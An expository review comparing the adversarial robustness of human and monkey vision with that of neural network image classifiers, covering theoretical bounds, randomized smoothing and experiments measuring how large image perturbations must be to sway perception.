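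A compromise is to judge a hurried answer against a considered one. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed people photographs for a fifth of a second each. On ordinary colour photographs, people did worse than the networks. The researchers call the people who labelled the collection the "ultimate guardians" of right and wrong, and expect that observers with unlimited time and enough training would match the networks. This standard still defines the truth by human judgement, but an observer who has had only a glimpse can make errors because the correct answer doesn't depend on what that observer reports. Considered judgement still has no error region, because it is the standard for correctness.

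### Random slips don't form an error region

The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues applies only to a fixed set of errors. Suppose a person always recognises the object but presses the wrong key on a random 1% of trials. This person would be 99% accurate, the same as a classifier that always mislabels the same 1% of pictures. If the pictures are points on a high-dimensional sphere, the theorem implies that most of them are close to one the classifier mislabels. But the person has the same 1% chance of pressing the wrong key for every picture, so an adversary can't make an error more likely by changing the picture.

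Showing every picture twice would distinguish the classifier from the person. The classifier would be wrong both times on 1% of pictures and would never be wrong exactly once. The person would be wrong both times on 0.01% of pictures and wrong exactly once on about 2%.

A defender of the theorems could reply that the person acts as a fixed classifier on each single trial, and that the theorems hold for each of these classifiers. This is true, but the nearby errors are in different places on different trials. The adversary has to choose a change before knowing which classifier the person will be, and a change that would have worked on one trial usually fails on the next. (Storing the person's first answers, as in Dai and Gifford's room, removes this protection by making the slips permanent.)

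Real human errors are a mixture of slips and errors that depend on the picture. In the 2017 experiments, people failed to answer within the 1.5 seconds allowed on 1.2% of trials, which looks like a slip. Most other errors depended on the picture. People called 11.7% of cats dogs, but the figure would have been about 1.4% if errors had been spread evenly over the other 15 categories. People also agree on which pictures are hard. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (2021), Jang, McCormack and Tong measured how much noise 20 people could tolerate in each of 800 pictures. When they split the people into two random groups, the two groups' results had a correlation of 0.94.

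The fix suggested for Dai and Gifford's room also works here, if the error region contains only the pictures that the person gets wrong at least half the time. But an ordinary accuracy score doesn't determine the size of that region. If a person is wrong on 5% of trials, the region could contain anywhere from none of the pictures to 10% of them.

### What errors in random noise imply

Ford and colleagues apply the theorems without assuming anything about how photographs are distributed. They start from a single photograph that the classifier labels correctly and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value. The noisy versions form a cloud around the photograph. The experimenter knows the exact shape of this cloud, so it doesn't matter that photographs themselves fill so little of the cube.

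Let μ now be the share of noisy versions that the classifier gets wrong. The half-space result then applies as it did to image generators, with σ replacing the smoothness constant L, so at least half of the noisy versions lie within σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. If the classifier gets 1% of versions wrong and σ = 0.1, this distance is 2.33σ, or about 0.23. The noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 5.5, and a picture with 150,528 values by about 39.

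The theorem limits the distance from noisy versions of a photograph to the nearest error, but not the distance from the clean photograph. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a CIFAR-10 photograph and everything within a distance of 5.71 of it, and mislabels everything farther away. With noise of σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy versions land outside this ball. The clean photograph is 5.71 from the nearest error, while the typical noisy version is only about 0.16 from one, which is within the theorem's limit.

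Such a classifier would behave oddly, because raising σ from 0.1 to 0.11 would raise its error rate from 1% to nearly 100%. Real networks are closer to the opposite extreme, where the boundary near the photograph is almost flat, so the clean photograph is also about 2.33σ from an error. In one of Ford and colleagues' examples, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest image classified as a poodle would be 0.246 from the clean photograph, and a search found one at 0.189. Across several networks, the distance from most clean photographs to the nearest error found was close to the prediction for a flat boundary.

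Networks that better resist small adversarial changes aren't always more accurate in noise. Ford and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier trained on adversarial examples. It resisted small adversarial changes better than an ordinary network, but in noise with σ = 0.3 it was right only 78.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. A person's accuracy in noise therefore doesn't determine how close a clean photograph is to an error.

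### How well people see through noise

People are far from perfect at recognizing objects in noise. In the 2017 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues showed five people grey photographs at 30% of normal contrast, with a random amount between −w and w added to every pixel. Choosing from 16 options, people identified 80.5% of the objects correctly without noise and 75.1% with w = 0.1, while the accuracy of the best of three networks fell from 89.9% to 44.0%. The table gives the values of w at which people and networks reached about the same accuracy.

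| Observer | w at about 46% correct | w at about 17% correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 0.06 | 0.10 |

People can tolerate more noise when they have unlimited time and colour pictures. In preliminary tests, Dodge and Karam found that people still classified dogs accurately when the noise had a standard deviation of 100 brightness levels out of 255. Noise that strong would move a picture with 150,528 values by about 150, or less once values beyond black or white are cut off.

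People have mostly lost this advantage over machines. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people on 12 kinds of distortion in 82,880 trials. People did better than standard networks on nearly all of them, but a network trained on one kind of distortion did better than people on that kind. It often failed on other kinds, including noise that looks much the same to people. Jang and colleagues mixed pictures with noise and found that people were right half the time when the picture made up 25.5% of the mixture, whereas standard networks needed 53.5%. One network trained on noisy pictures did better than all 20 people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best vision models now match or outperform people on distorted pictures, including ones with artificial distortions that were probably absent from the models' training data.

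People improve with practice too. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) trained 20 people on 800 noisy pictures over four sessions. Afterwards they could recognise new pictures in heavier noise than before. In a second experiment, people who had practised only on animals improved on animals but not on vehicles and furniture. A person's error rate in noise therefore depends on what they have practised, not only on their eyes.

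Suppose a person got a quarter of the noisy versions of some photograph wrong at w = 0.1, and always the same quarter. For this evenly spread noise, the theorem's limit on the distance to an error is about 0.08·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), so half of the noisy versions would lie within 0.054 of an error. In a grey picture, that is the same as changing one pixel by 14 brightness levels out of 255. So the person would have to give reliably different answers to two noisy pictures that look identical.

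People surely don't do this. Many of their errors must instead come from certain photographs that they get wrong in nearly every noisy version, as the 19.5% error rate without noise suggests. The other errors must vary from one viewing to the next. Vision scientists call this variation internal noise when it arises inside the observer.

### Noise that protects the observer

Internal noise causes errors, but it also limits what an adversary can do. The clearest proof comes from randomized smoothing, a method for defending networks. It adds fresh, normally distributed noise to a picture many times, has a classifier label each noisy version, and takes the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an adversary must alter the picture to change that label. The theorem allows the classifier to be "any deterministic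 or random function", so it could be a brain that adds noise and errors of its own.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved a related result about single answers, which is more useful for people. Let p be the probability that the observer gives the right answer, with noise of standard deviation σ on every input value. If an adversary moves the picture by a distance d, the new probability is at least

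Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

An observer who starts at 99% accuracy is still right at least 91% of the time after a change of length σ, and at least 63% after a change of 2σ. Reducing accuracy to 50% takes a change of at least 2.33σ.

Cohen and colleagues prove their version by looking for the observer who is easiest to mislead:

1. The noise turns the original picture into one cloud of possible inputs and the altered picture into another. The two clouds have the same shape, and their centres are d apart.
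2. The observer is right on a share p of the first cloud. The adversary would like the observer to be right on as little of the second cloud as possible.
3. The worst observer therefore makes errors on the inputs that are much more common in the second cloud than in the first.
4. How much more common an input is depends only on how far along the line from one centre to the other it lies. The worst observer's boundary is therefore flat and at right angles to that line.
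5. For a flat boundary, the share of correct answers falls exactly as the formula states. No other observer can do worse.

Flat boundaries are the extreme case in Ford's theorem too, which is why 2.33σ appears in both results. Both can be true of the same person. On any one trial, internal noise produces a noisy version of the picture, and an error often lies within 2.33σ of that version. But the adversary has to choose the change before the noise occurs, and then needs at least 2.33σ to halve the person's accuracy. In the example with the ball, an adversary would typically need a change of 0.16 if they could see the noise first, and about 1.4 if they couldn't.

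When there are many possible labels, the most common answer may change before its probability falls to 50%, or after. If p₁ is the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up, Cohen and colleagues guarantee the answer up to a distance of

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If people called a particular picture a cat 77.5% of the time and a dog 11.7% of the time, "cat" would remain the most common answer for any picture within a distance of 0.97σ of it.

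The guarantee can be far too cautious. A person who slips on 1% of trials and otherwise never errs gets a guarantee of only 2.33σ, although no change of any size would mislead them. The guarantee also requires an observer who can recognize pictures despite the noise. Using noise with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee their ImageNet networks' answers on 49% of pictures against changes of up to 0.5. Salman and colleagues raised this to 56% with better training. To guarantee any answers against changes of 3, Cohen and colleagues needed σ = 1, which equals the whole range from black to white. Accuracy on unaltered pictures then fell to 44%, and the guarantee covered only 12% of pictures.

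### How noisy is an eye?

For people, σ is the amount of noise on the screen that would have the same effect as the noise in the eye and brain. (Dohmatob's σ instead describes how much the members of a class vary.) Some of this noise comes from the light itself, because photons arrive at random. If a patch of retina receives N photons on average, the actual number typically differs from N by about √N.

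We can roughly estimate the photon noise in the 2017 experiment. The average grey had a brightness of 41 candelas per square metre, each pixel was 1/85 of a degree wide, and each picture was visible for 0.2 seconds. About 18,000 photons from one pixel would enter the eye through a pupil 4 mm wide. If the cones absorbed a tenth of them, the count would vary by about 2.4%, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.01. By itself, this noise guarantees only that an adversary needs a change of at least 0.025, equivalent to changing one pixel by six brightness levels, to take an observer from 99% to 50%.

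The nervous system adds more noise, and the accuracy figures suggest an upper limit on the total. Noise added to the screen lowers accuracy substantially only if it is not much weaker than the observer's internal noise. At w = 0.35, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 cut accuracy from 80.5% to 45.6%. If the internal noise had been equivalent to 0.4, the added noise would have raised the total by only 12%, which could hardly have caused such a large drop. A generous estimate for σ is therefore 0.2, which gives a guarantee of about 0.5.

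In the tests on food pictures, an undefended network failed at about that distance, and the most robust networks withstood several times as much. The noise guarantee is therefore too weak to explain why people seem more robust than networks. If people do withstand changes of 5 or 10, the explanation must be in how they use what they see.

Noise may explain more about very fine patterns. The guarantee depends on how large a change is compared with the noise in the same direction, and noise that arises after the eye's optics matters more where the optics have weakened the pattern. For stripes as fine as the spacing between neighbouring cones, blur leaves about 1% of the contrast, so noise in the cones has the same effect as noise a hundred times stronger on the screen. By the same rough calculation, an adversary who relied on such stripes would need a change of about 2.5 to overcome the photon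 noise alone.

Higher resolution makes little difference to the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that their formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions, but larger pictures can tolerate more noise per value before the object disappears. Photon noise behaves similarly. If a pixel is split into four, each part sends a quarter of the photons, so σ doubles. The distance between any two pictures also doubles, as it did with copied pixels, so the guarantee stays the same relative to that distance.

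### Changes that an observer cannot see

Another argument doesn't require an estimate of the noise. If an observer can't tell two pictures apart by any response, the observer can't do so by naming the object, and so must give each label as often to one picture as to the other.

The argument also works when the observer can tell the pictures apart slightly. Suppose an experimenter shows picture A or picture B with equal probability, and the observer guesses which it was. Let q be the largest share of correct guesses that the observer could achieve by any method. One method is to guess A whenever the picture looks like a cat. If the observer says "cat" to A with probability a and to B with probability b, this method is right on a share (1 + a − b)/2 of trials. That can't be more than q, so

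a − b ≤ 2q − 1.

If an observer can tell two pictures apart with at most 55% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, the rates at which the observer labels them "cat" can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If a change to a picture lowers that rate from 99% to 50%, the observer could tell the original from the changed picture with at least 74.5% accuracy.

If a change is invisible to an observer, it can't change that observer's label. This also holds for the network that changed its label from "peacock" to "scorpion", because it could distinguish the original and altered pictures perfectly.

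Over the thousand frames between a cat and a dog, a noisy observer can say "cat" slightly less often with each frame, whereas a fixed classifier switches labels between two adjacent frames. Going from 99% to 1% over the whole sequence takes a drop of about a tenth of a percentage point per frame, and a person who used the label to tell neighbouring frames apart would be right only 50.05% of the time.

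The argument holds only for the same observer under the same conditions. Someone who compares two pictures side by side for a minute may notice a change that they would miss in a fifth of a second. If no possible test could show that they detect the change in the brief view, it can't affect the label they give in that view. But knowing that a change is visible only on careful inspection tells us little about whether it could affect what someone sees at a glance. Practice also matters, since Jang and Tong's volunteers learned to see objects in noise that had previously hidden them.

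Saying that two pictures look the same is also weaker evidence than failing to tell them apart. An observer might report no difference and still guess correctly on 60% of trials, in which case the probability of giving a particular label could differ by up to 20 percentage points between the pictures. Researchers who call a change imperceptible have often only looked at it themselves.

The argument also leaves open small changes that are easy to see, such as the line drawings that Dai and Gifford suggest.

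## How large are the changes that sway human and monkey vision?

Experimenters usually alter a picture until a neural network changes its answer, then test whether people, or cells in a monkey's brain, respond to the same alteration. The alterations that changed most people's answers were several times larger than 4.7, the ℓ2 distance that Dai and Gifford's theorem shows is enough to change the classification of half the images in any interesting class. Smaller alterations had faint effects on people but strong effects on single cells in monkeys' brains.

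The studies used pictures of different sizes, some of them grey, so the ℓ2 distances below are converted to those for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with the same mean squared change per value. Some studies limited only the largest change to any one value. For those, the distance below is the largest that the limit allows, and the actual distance may have been smaller.

Typical photographs are about 130 apart on this scale, a mean squared difference of 0.11 per value. Pasting a patch of one photograph into another therefore changes the picture by about 4.7 if the patch is 8 by 8 pixels, and about 30 if it is 52 by 52.

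### Cats and dogs at a glance

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about a fifteenth of a second each. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed each photograph to cut short further processing. People then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog" or "spider" and "snake".

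The researchers gave networks a first layer that blurred the picture as an eye does. In the main test, the alterations fooled ten networks at once and changed values by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, a distance of up to 49. To leave room for these alterations, the researchers first squeezed each photograph into a narrower range of brightness, which cut its contrast to 69%. Two typical photographs at that contrast would be about 89 apart, so the alterations were up to 55% of that distance.

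Any pattern of that strength makes a picture harder to see, so as a control, people also saw photographs with the alteration turned upside down. This kept its size and texture, but it no longer lined up with the object. About two-thirds of people did worse with the upright alteration than with the inverted one. The average error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright alteration.

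Another condition tested whether slightly larger alterations, of up to 40 brightness levels or a distance of up to 61, pushed people towards a particular answer. For example, someone might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. People chose the intended answer more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. The bias was clear only in quick answers.

With unlimited time, people generally gave the original label. Elsayed and colleagues take this as evidence that the alterations had not changed the true class, so the answers given at a glance were real mistakes. In a later test with cats and dogs and no time limit, people still made slightly more errors with the upright alterations (13.5%) than with the inverted ones (8.9%). The alterations may therefore work partly by covering up details that distinguish the animals.

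### Which picture looks more like a cat?

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the later test, which mostly used smaller alterations. People saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The alterations changed each value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels, so the distances were at most 3.0, 6.1, 12 and 24 respectively. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments.

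One experiment used two versions of a photograph of a cat, one of which the networks scored as more catlike. People tended to choose the same version, but they might have been picking the sharper picture. Another experiment started from a photograph of something else and compared an alteration towards "cat" with the mirror image of that alteration. The best-controlled experiment compared an alteration towards "cat" with one towards "truck". People had to pick the more catlike picture in some blocks and the more trucklike one in others, so a general preference for one version could not have produced the result.

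Averaged over all sizes of alteration, people's choices matched the networks' 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. Even the smallest alterations had an effect. In the experiment with two targets, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, while a network not used to design the alterations did so on 85%.

A 52% preference is weak. In a standard model of such comparisons, each picture gives a noisy impression of how catlike it is, with a standard deviation of 1, and a 52% preference means that the average impressions of the two pictures differ by only 0.07. The average would have to shift by 2.33, about 33 times as much, for an observer who calls a picture a cat 99% of the time to do so only half the time. Inattentive answers pull the score towards 50%, so the real difference may be somewhat larger than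 0.07. Consistent with this, people made few errors when classifying single pictures, even with the largest alterations.

The alterations that swayed people most had visible structure. People preferred alterations designed with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of a picture directly, to those designed with convolutional networks, which start with small neighbourhoods. The self-attention alterations contained more edges, and people tended, weakly, to choose the picture whose alteration had stronger edges (the correlation was 0.16). This fits Dai and Gifford's suggestion that people are especially sensitive to lines.

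A choice in the predicted direction doesn't always reflect what someone sees. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone asked people to work out which label a machine had given to a picture. When an attack changed only 2% of the pixels, near the border, 87% of people did better than chance. They may have recognised what the added patch resembled while still seeing the main object clearly. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers objected that agreement between people and machines was weak, varied greatly between people and pictures, and depended on which answers were available. It fell to near chance once they controlled for these factors.

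### Alterations from robust networks

Gaziv and colleagues switched most people's answers with alterations of length 30. These worked because they were designed by a network trained to resist changes of up to 3. Alterations designed by an ordinary network barely affected people at lengths of up to 30.

The 119 people in these experiments saw each picture for a fifth of a second, with no masking pattern afterwards. The pictures spanned about 6 degrees of the visual field. Varying the viewing time between a tenth and eight-tenths of a second made little difference to how often people chose a category other than the original one. The effect also wasn't limited to photographs from the test collection. People gave the intended answer nearly as often for pictures taken from the internet and social media (55%, compared with 60%).

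By a distance of about 9, people were choosing the intended animal more than 10% of the time. Blending in a photograph of that animal didn't reach that rate at any distance up to 30. But disrupting people's answers took changes about twice as large as those that disrupted networks of the same kind to the same degree.

The blending control doesn't rule out the possibility that the changes contained a recognisable object, although the networks didn't simply paste objects in. A blend spreads the photograph thinly over the whole picture, but a distance of 30 is also enough to paste in a small picture of a dog at full contrast, 52 pixels wide, which would span about 1.4 degrees on the screen. Someone who saw a large cat and a small dog might choose either from a list of nine animals.

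It is also unclear whether people who chose "dog" were making a mistake. If the altered picture still looked like a dog after careful study, they were right, and their answer would count as a failure under the prediction-change definition but not under the error-region definition. The experiment that briefly showed altered pictures of cats and dogs avoids this problem, because people with more time reverted to the original label.

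### From a human face to a monkey's

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) altered greyscale pictures of human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look human, and patterns of noise to look like faces. People saw each picture for at least a second and chose between two answers. Half the pictures were unaltered, and the analysis included only people who got more than 95% of those right.

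The changes ranged from 21 to 43 in distance. Some came from an ensemble of 14 networks, as in the earlier experiments, and these hardly affected people, whatever the size of the change. Others came from a network fitted to recordings from 22 face-selective cells in a monkey. Simpler methods blended each picture with the nearest example of the target category.

The best method differed between the three tasks. The table gives the distance at which it succeeded half the time on people.

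| Change | Best method | Distance for 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | Network fitted to monkey cells | 42 |
| Monkey face to human face | Blending, after aligning the faces | 36 |
| Noise to human face | Blending | 13, extrapolated |

Blurred, noisy and inverted control pictures misled people much less often, so the alterations did more than degrade the originals. But the alterations were not small. The nearest monkey face in a set of 250 was at a distance of about 80 from a typical human face, so an even blend of the two changes the picture by about 40. The figure for noise is below the smallest alteration tested and could plausibly be from 5 to 18. The instructions also told people to decide whether each picture was a face, which encourages them to find one.

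Fourteen networks given the same task with human and monkey faces failed at distances of 2.2 and 3.2. Yuan and colleagues report that people withstood over 100 times as much change, but they measured mean squared change, which grows with the square of the distance. In ℓ2 distance, people withstood 19 times as much change when human faces were changed to monkey faces and 11 times as much in the other direction. Even these ratios overstate the difference, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, because they could search the networks directly for changes that worked but could not do the same with people.

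### Single cells are easier to sway

Researchers found some of the smallest effective changes by recording inside the brain. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where cells respond to complex objects. The monkey saw each picture for a tenth of a second.

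To find effective changes, the researchers built a model of the sites and improved it over six days:

1. They started with a network trained to resist attacks and linked it to the 21 sites.
2. For each site, they searched the model for small changes that should raise or lower the site's response as far as possible.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures and measured the real responses.
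4. They retrained the model on those responses and repeated the search on new photographs the next day.

They then compared the sites with single units near the output of several networks. They divided each change in response by the amount that the site's or unit's response normally varies between photographs. By this measure, an ordinary network's units were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, while units in networks trained to resist attacks were slightly less sensitive. The comparison was biased toward making the monkey's sites look less sensitive, because the researchers could search the networks directly but had only an approximate model of the monkey's brain.

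Each site responded more to some kinds of object than to others. For pictures from a site's least preferred category, an average change of 4.0 was enough to raise the response to the level of its most preferred category. With a change of 10, the average response reached 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the preferred category. The altered pictures usually didn't look like anything in the preferred category.

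A site can be treated as a classifier with two labels, depending on whether its average response to a picture is above or below some fixed rate. The theorems can then be applied to it, although it doesn't name objects as an observer does. Many cells contribute to a person's or monkey's answer, and combining them may offer protection. Suppose a later stage averages 100 cells, all equally sensitive but each to a different pattern at right angles to the others. To shift the average as much as one cell's response, an adversary has to divide the change among 100 patterns, which raises the total distance needed tenfold, from 4 to 40. If the cells are all sensitive to the same pattern, averaging gives no protection.

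Yuan and colleagues' recordings look consistent with such protection. They trained a simple classifier on the combined responses of face-selective cells in two monkeys, and it identified unaltered human and monkey faces with about 98% accuracy. At a distance of 43, their best method made it mistake only 21% of human faces for monkey faces. By extrapolation, making it mistake half of them would take a distance of about 49. But their model of the cells used an ordinary network and about 1,000 pictures, while Guo and colleagues used a robust network and 100,000 samples. The gap between 4 and 49 may be due as much to the quality of the search as to the number of cells. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the brain corrects for its sensitive cells or whether monkeys' recognition is less robust than it seems.

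### What people can see at all

A separate line of work measures when people notice a change, whatever they call the picture. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, used models of vision to predict the most and least noticeable changes to a photograph. A model turns the picture x into a list of responses f(x), to which the researchers add equal random noise. Small changes are easy to notice if they move the responses far compared with the noise. The matrix

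J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(∂f/∂x)

describes how far each small change moves them. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the most noticeable change, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue is the least noticeable. The predicted threshold along an eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is now its eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is 10,000 times another, its change should be visible at a hundredth of the length.

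People saw an original photograph and a distorted version for a second each, in random order, and chose the more distorted one. The threshold was the length of the distortion at which they were right 75% of the time. Ten observers took part in the tests of an object-recognition network's layers, and 19 in the tests of models trained on people's ratings of picture quality. The tests used six photographs. Two of the models trained on ratings had matched them about equally well, but the one with 12 adjustable numbers, built to resemble an early relay station between the eye and the cortex, predicted the thresholds much better than the other, a general-purpose network with 436,908.

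The thresholds appear only in log-scale graphs, so they don't convert reliably to ℓ2 distances. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) adds that the method can't distinguish two models that predict the same most and least noticeable changes, however much their predictions differ for other changes.

Visibility thresholds, unlike attacks, can rule out smaller changes that would sway a label. By the inequality in the previous section, a change that lowers the rate of one label from 99% to 50% must let the observer tell the two pictures apart at least 74.5% of the time, which is almost exactly the 75% threshold. So if people told the pictures apart as well as they could, no change shorter than the threshold in the same direction could have had that effect on a label under the same viewing conditions. The threshold for the observer's most sensitive direction would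 rule out shorter changes in every direction. But finding that direction requires another search, and the change a model predicts to be most noticeable may not be the most noticeable to the observer.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could see the changes designed for the monkey. Fifty people judged whether two pictures, each shown for a tenth of a second, were identical, which was true on half the trials. When the difference was a change of length 1, they were right 51% of the time. Their accuracy was 97% on trials with two obviously different photographs, so they were paying attention.

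That result limits how much such a change could affect a label. One way to do the task is to name both pictures and answer "different" whenever the names differ. If the observer says "cat" to the original with probability a and to the altered picture with probability b, naming each independently, this method is right on a share

(1 + (a − b)²)/2

of trials. If 51% was the best people could do, then a and b differed by at most 0.14 on average. The limit covers only changes designed for one monkey's cells, seen for a tenth of a second.

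### Beside the theorem's figure

The table sets the main results beside the bound and beside ordinary distances between pictures.

| Result | ℓ2 distance | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, people | 1 | 51% correct at telling whether two pictures differ |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | At most 3.0 | 52% choose the predicted picture of two |
| Guo and colleagues, monkey cells | 4.0 | Response to a non-preferred picture reaches the preferred level |
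| Dai and Gifford | 4.7 | Bound for half of any interesting class |
| Gaziv and colleagues, first clear effect | About 9 | Over 10% choose the intended animal of nine |
| Gaziv and colleagues, largest main test | 30 | 60% choose the intended animal |
| Yuan and colleagues, faces | 36 and 42 | Half of answers switch between two options |
| Elsayed and colleagues | At most 49 | More errors between two options at a glance |
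| Nearest monkey face to a human face | About 80 | |
| Typical pair of photographs | About 130 | |
| Two pictures of random static | 158 | |

None of the four experiments on people's categories had people describe the pictures freely. The smallest effects were biases in a comparison, and the larger ones were changes in which option people chose from a fixed list. The closest task to free description was naming a single picture with unlimited time, and the alterations from ordinary networks had little effect on people's ability to do that.

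Guo and colleagues note that at distances above 20, anyone can fool people by pasting an object into the image, without using a model of vision. By that standard, the changes that switched most people's answers were not small. They were still much smaller than the distance between photographs, about a quarter of it in Gaziv and colleagues' study.

The cells' figure of 4.0 is close to the theorem's 4.7 only by coincidence. The theorem's figure depends on the size of the picture and the number of brightness levels, and applies to every way of dividing pictures into classes, whereas the cells' figure depends on which photographs the monkey saw and how good the model of its cells was.

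### Limits from above but not from below

If a change to a picture alters the viewer's answer, robustness for that picture and task is no greater than the size of the change. Gaziv and colleagues' results imply that, when people had to choose one of nine animals, the boundary between answers lay within a distance of 30 from most of the photographs.

Failing to find a small change that sways perception does not show that none exists. If Gaziv and colleagues had used only ordinary networks, they would have found that changes of length up to 30 had almost no effect on people. Guo and colleagues' model of the monkey's cells became better at finding sensitive directions as they gathered data. The response to a change of length 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, though the monkey's brain had presumably not become more sensitive.

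Even a search with full access to a network's gradients can miss a smaller change that would work. When Yuan and colleagues tried to turn noise into a human face for their 14 networks, the search needed a distance of 111 to succeed half the time. Replacing the noise with the nearest photograph of a face would have succeeded every time, at an average distance of 66.

The searches were even less direct for people, because every change designed using a network exploits something the network responds to. People may be sensitive to patterns that no current network responds to, so the distance to their nearest boundary could be much less than 30. No experiment so far distinguishes this from a distance close to 30.

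The results can't confirm or refute the theorems. For the photographs that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured, the cube theorem guarantees something only when the mean squared change exceeds 1/6 per value. In a picture of this size that is a distance of 158, more than twice the largest change that swayed people or monkeys' cells. Dai and Gifford's theorem needs no assumption about photographs, but most of the pictures it counts are barely recognisable patterns in static. It would therefore still be true if people named every photograph correctly after any change of length 10, and finding that a change of length 3 turned every cat into a dog would not be evidence for it.

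An experiment on the pictures that Dai and Gifford count would have to start with patterns that a person only just recognises. Removing a few pixels from such a pattern would probably make it unrecognisable.
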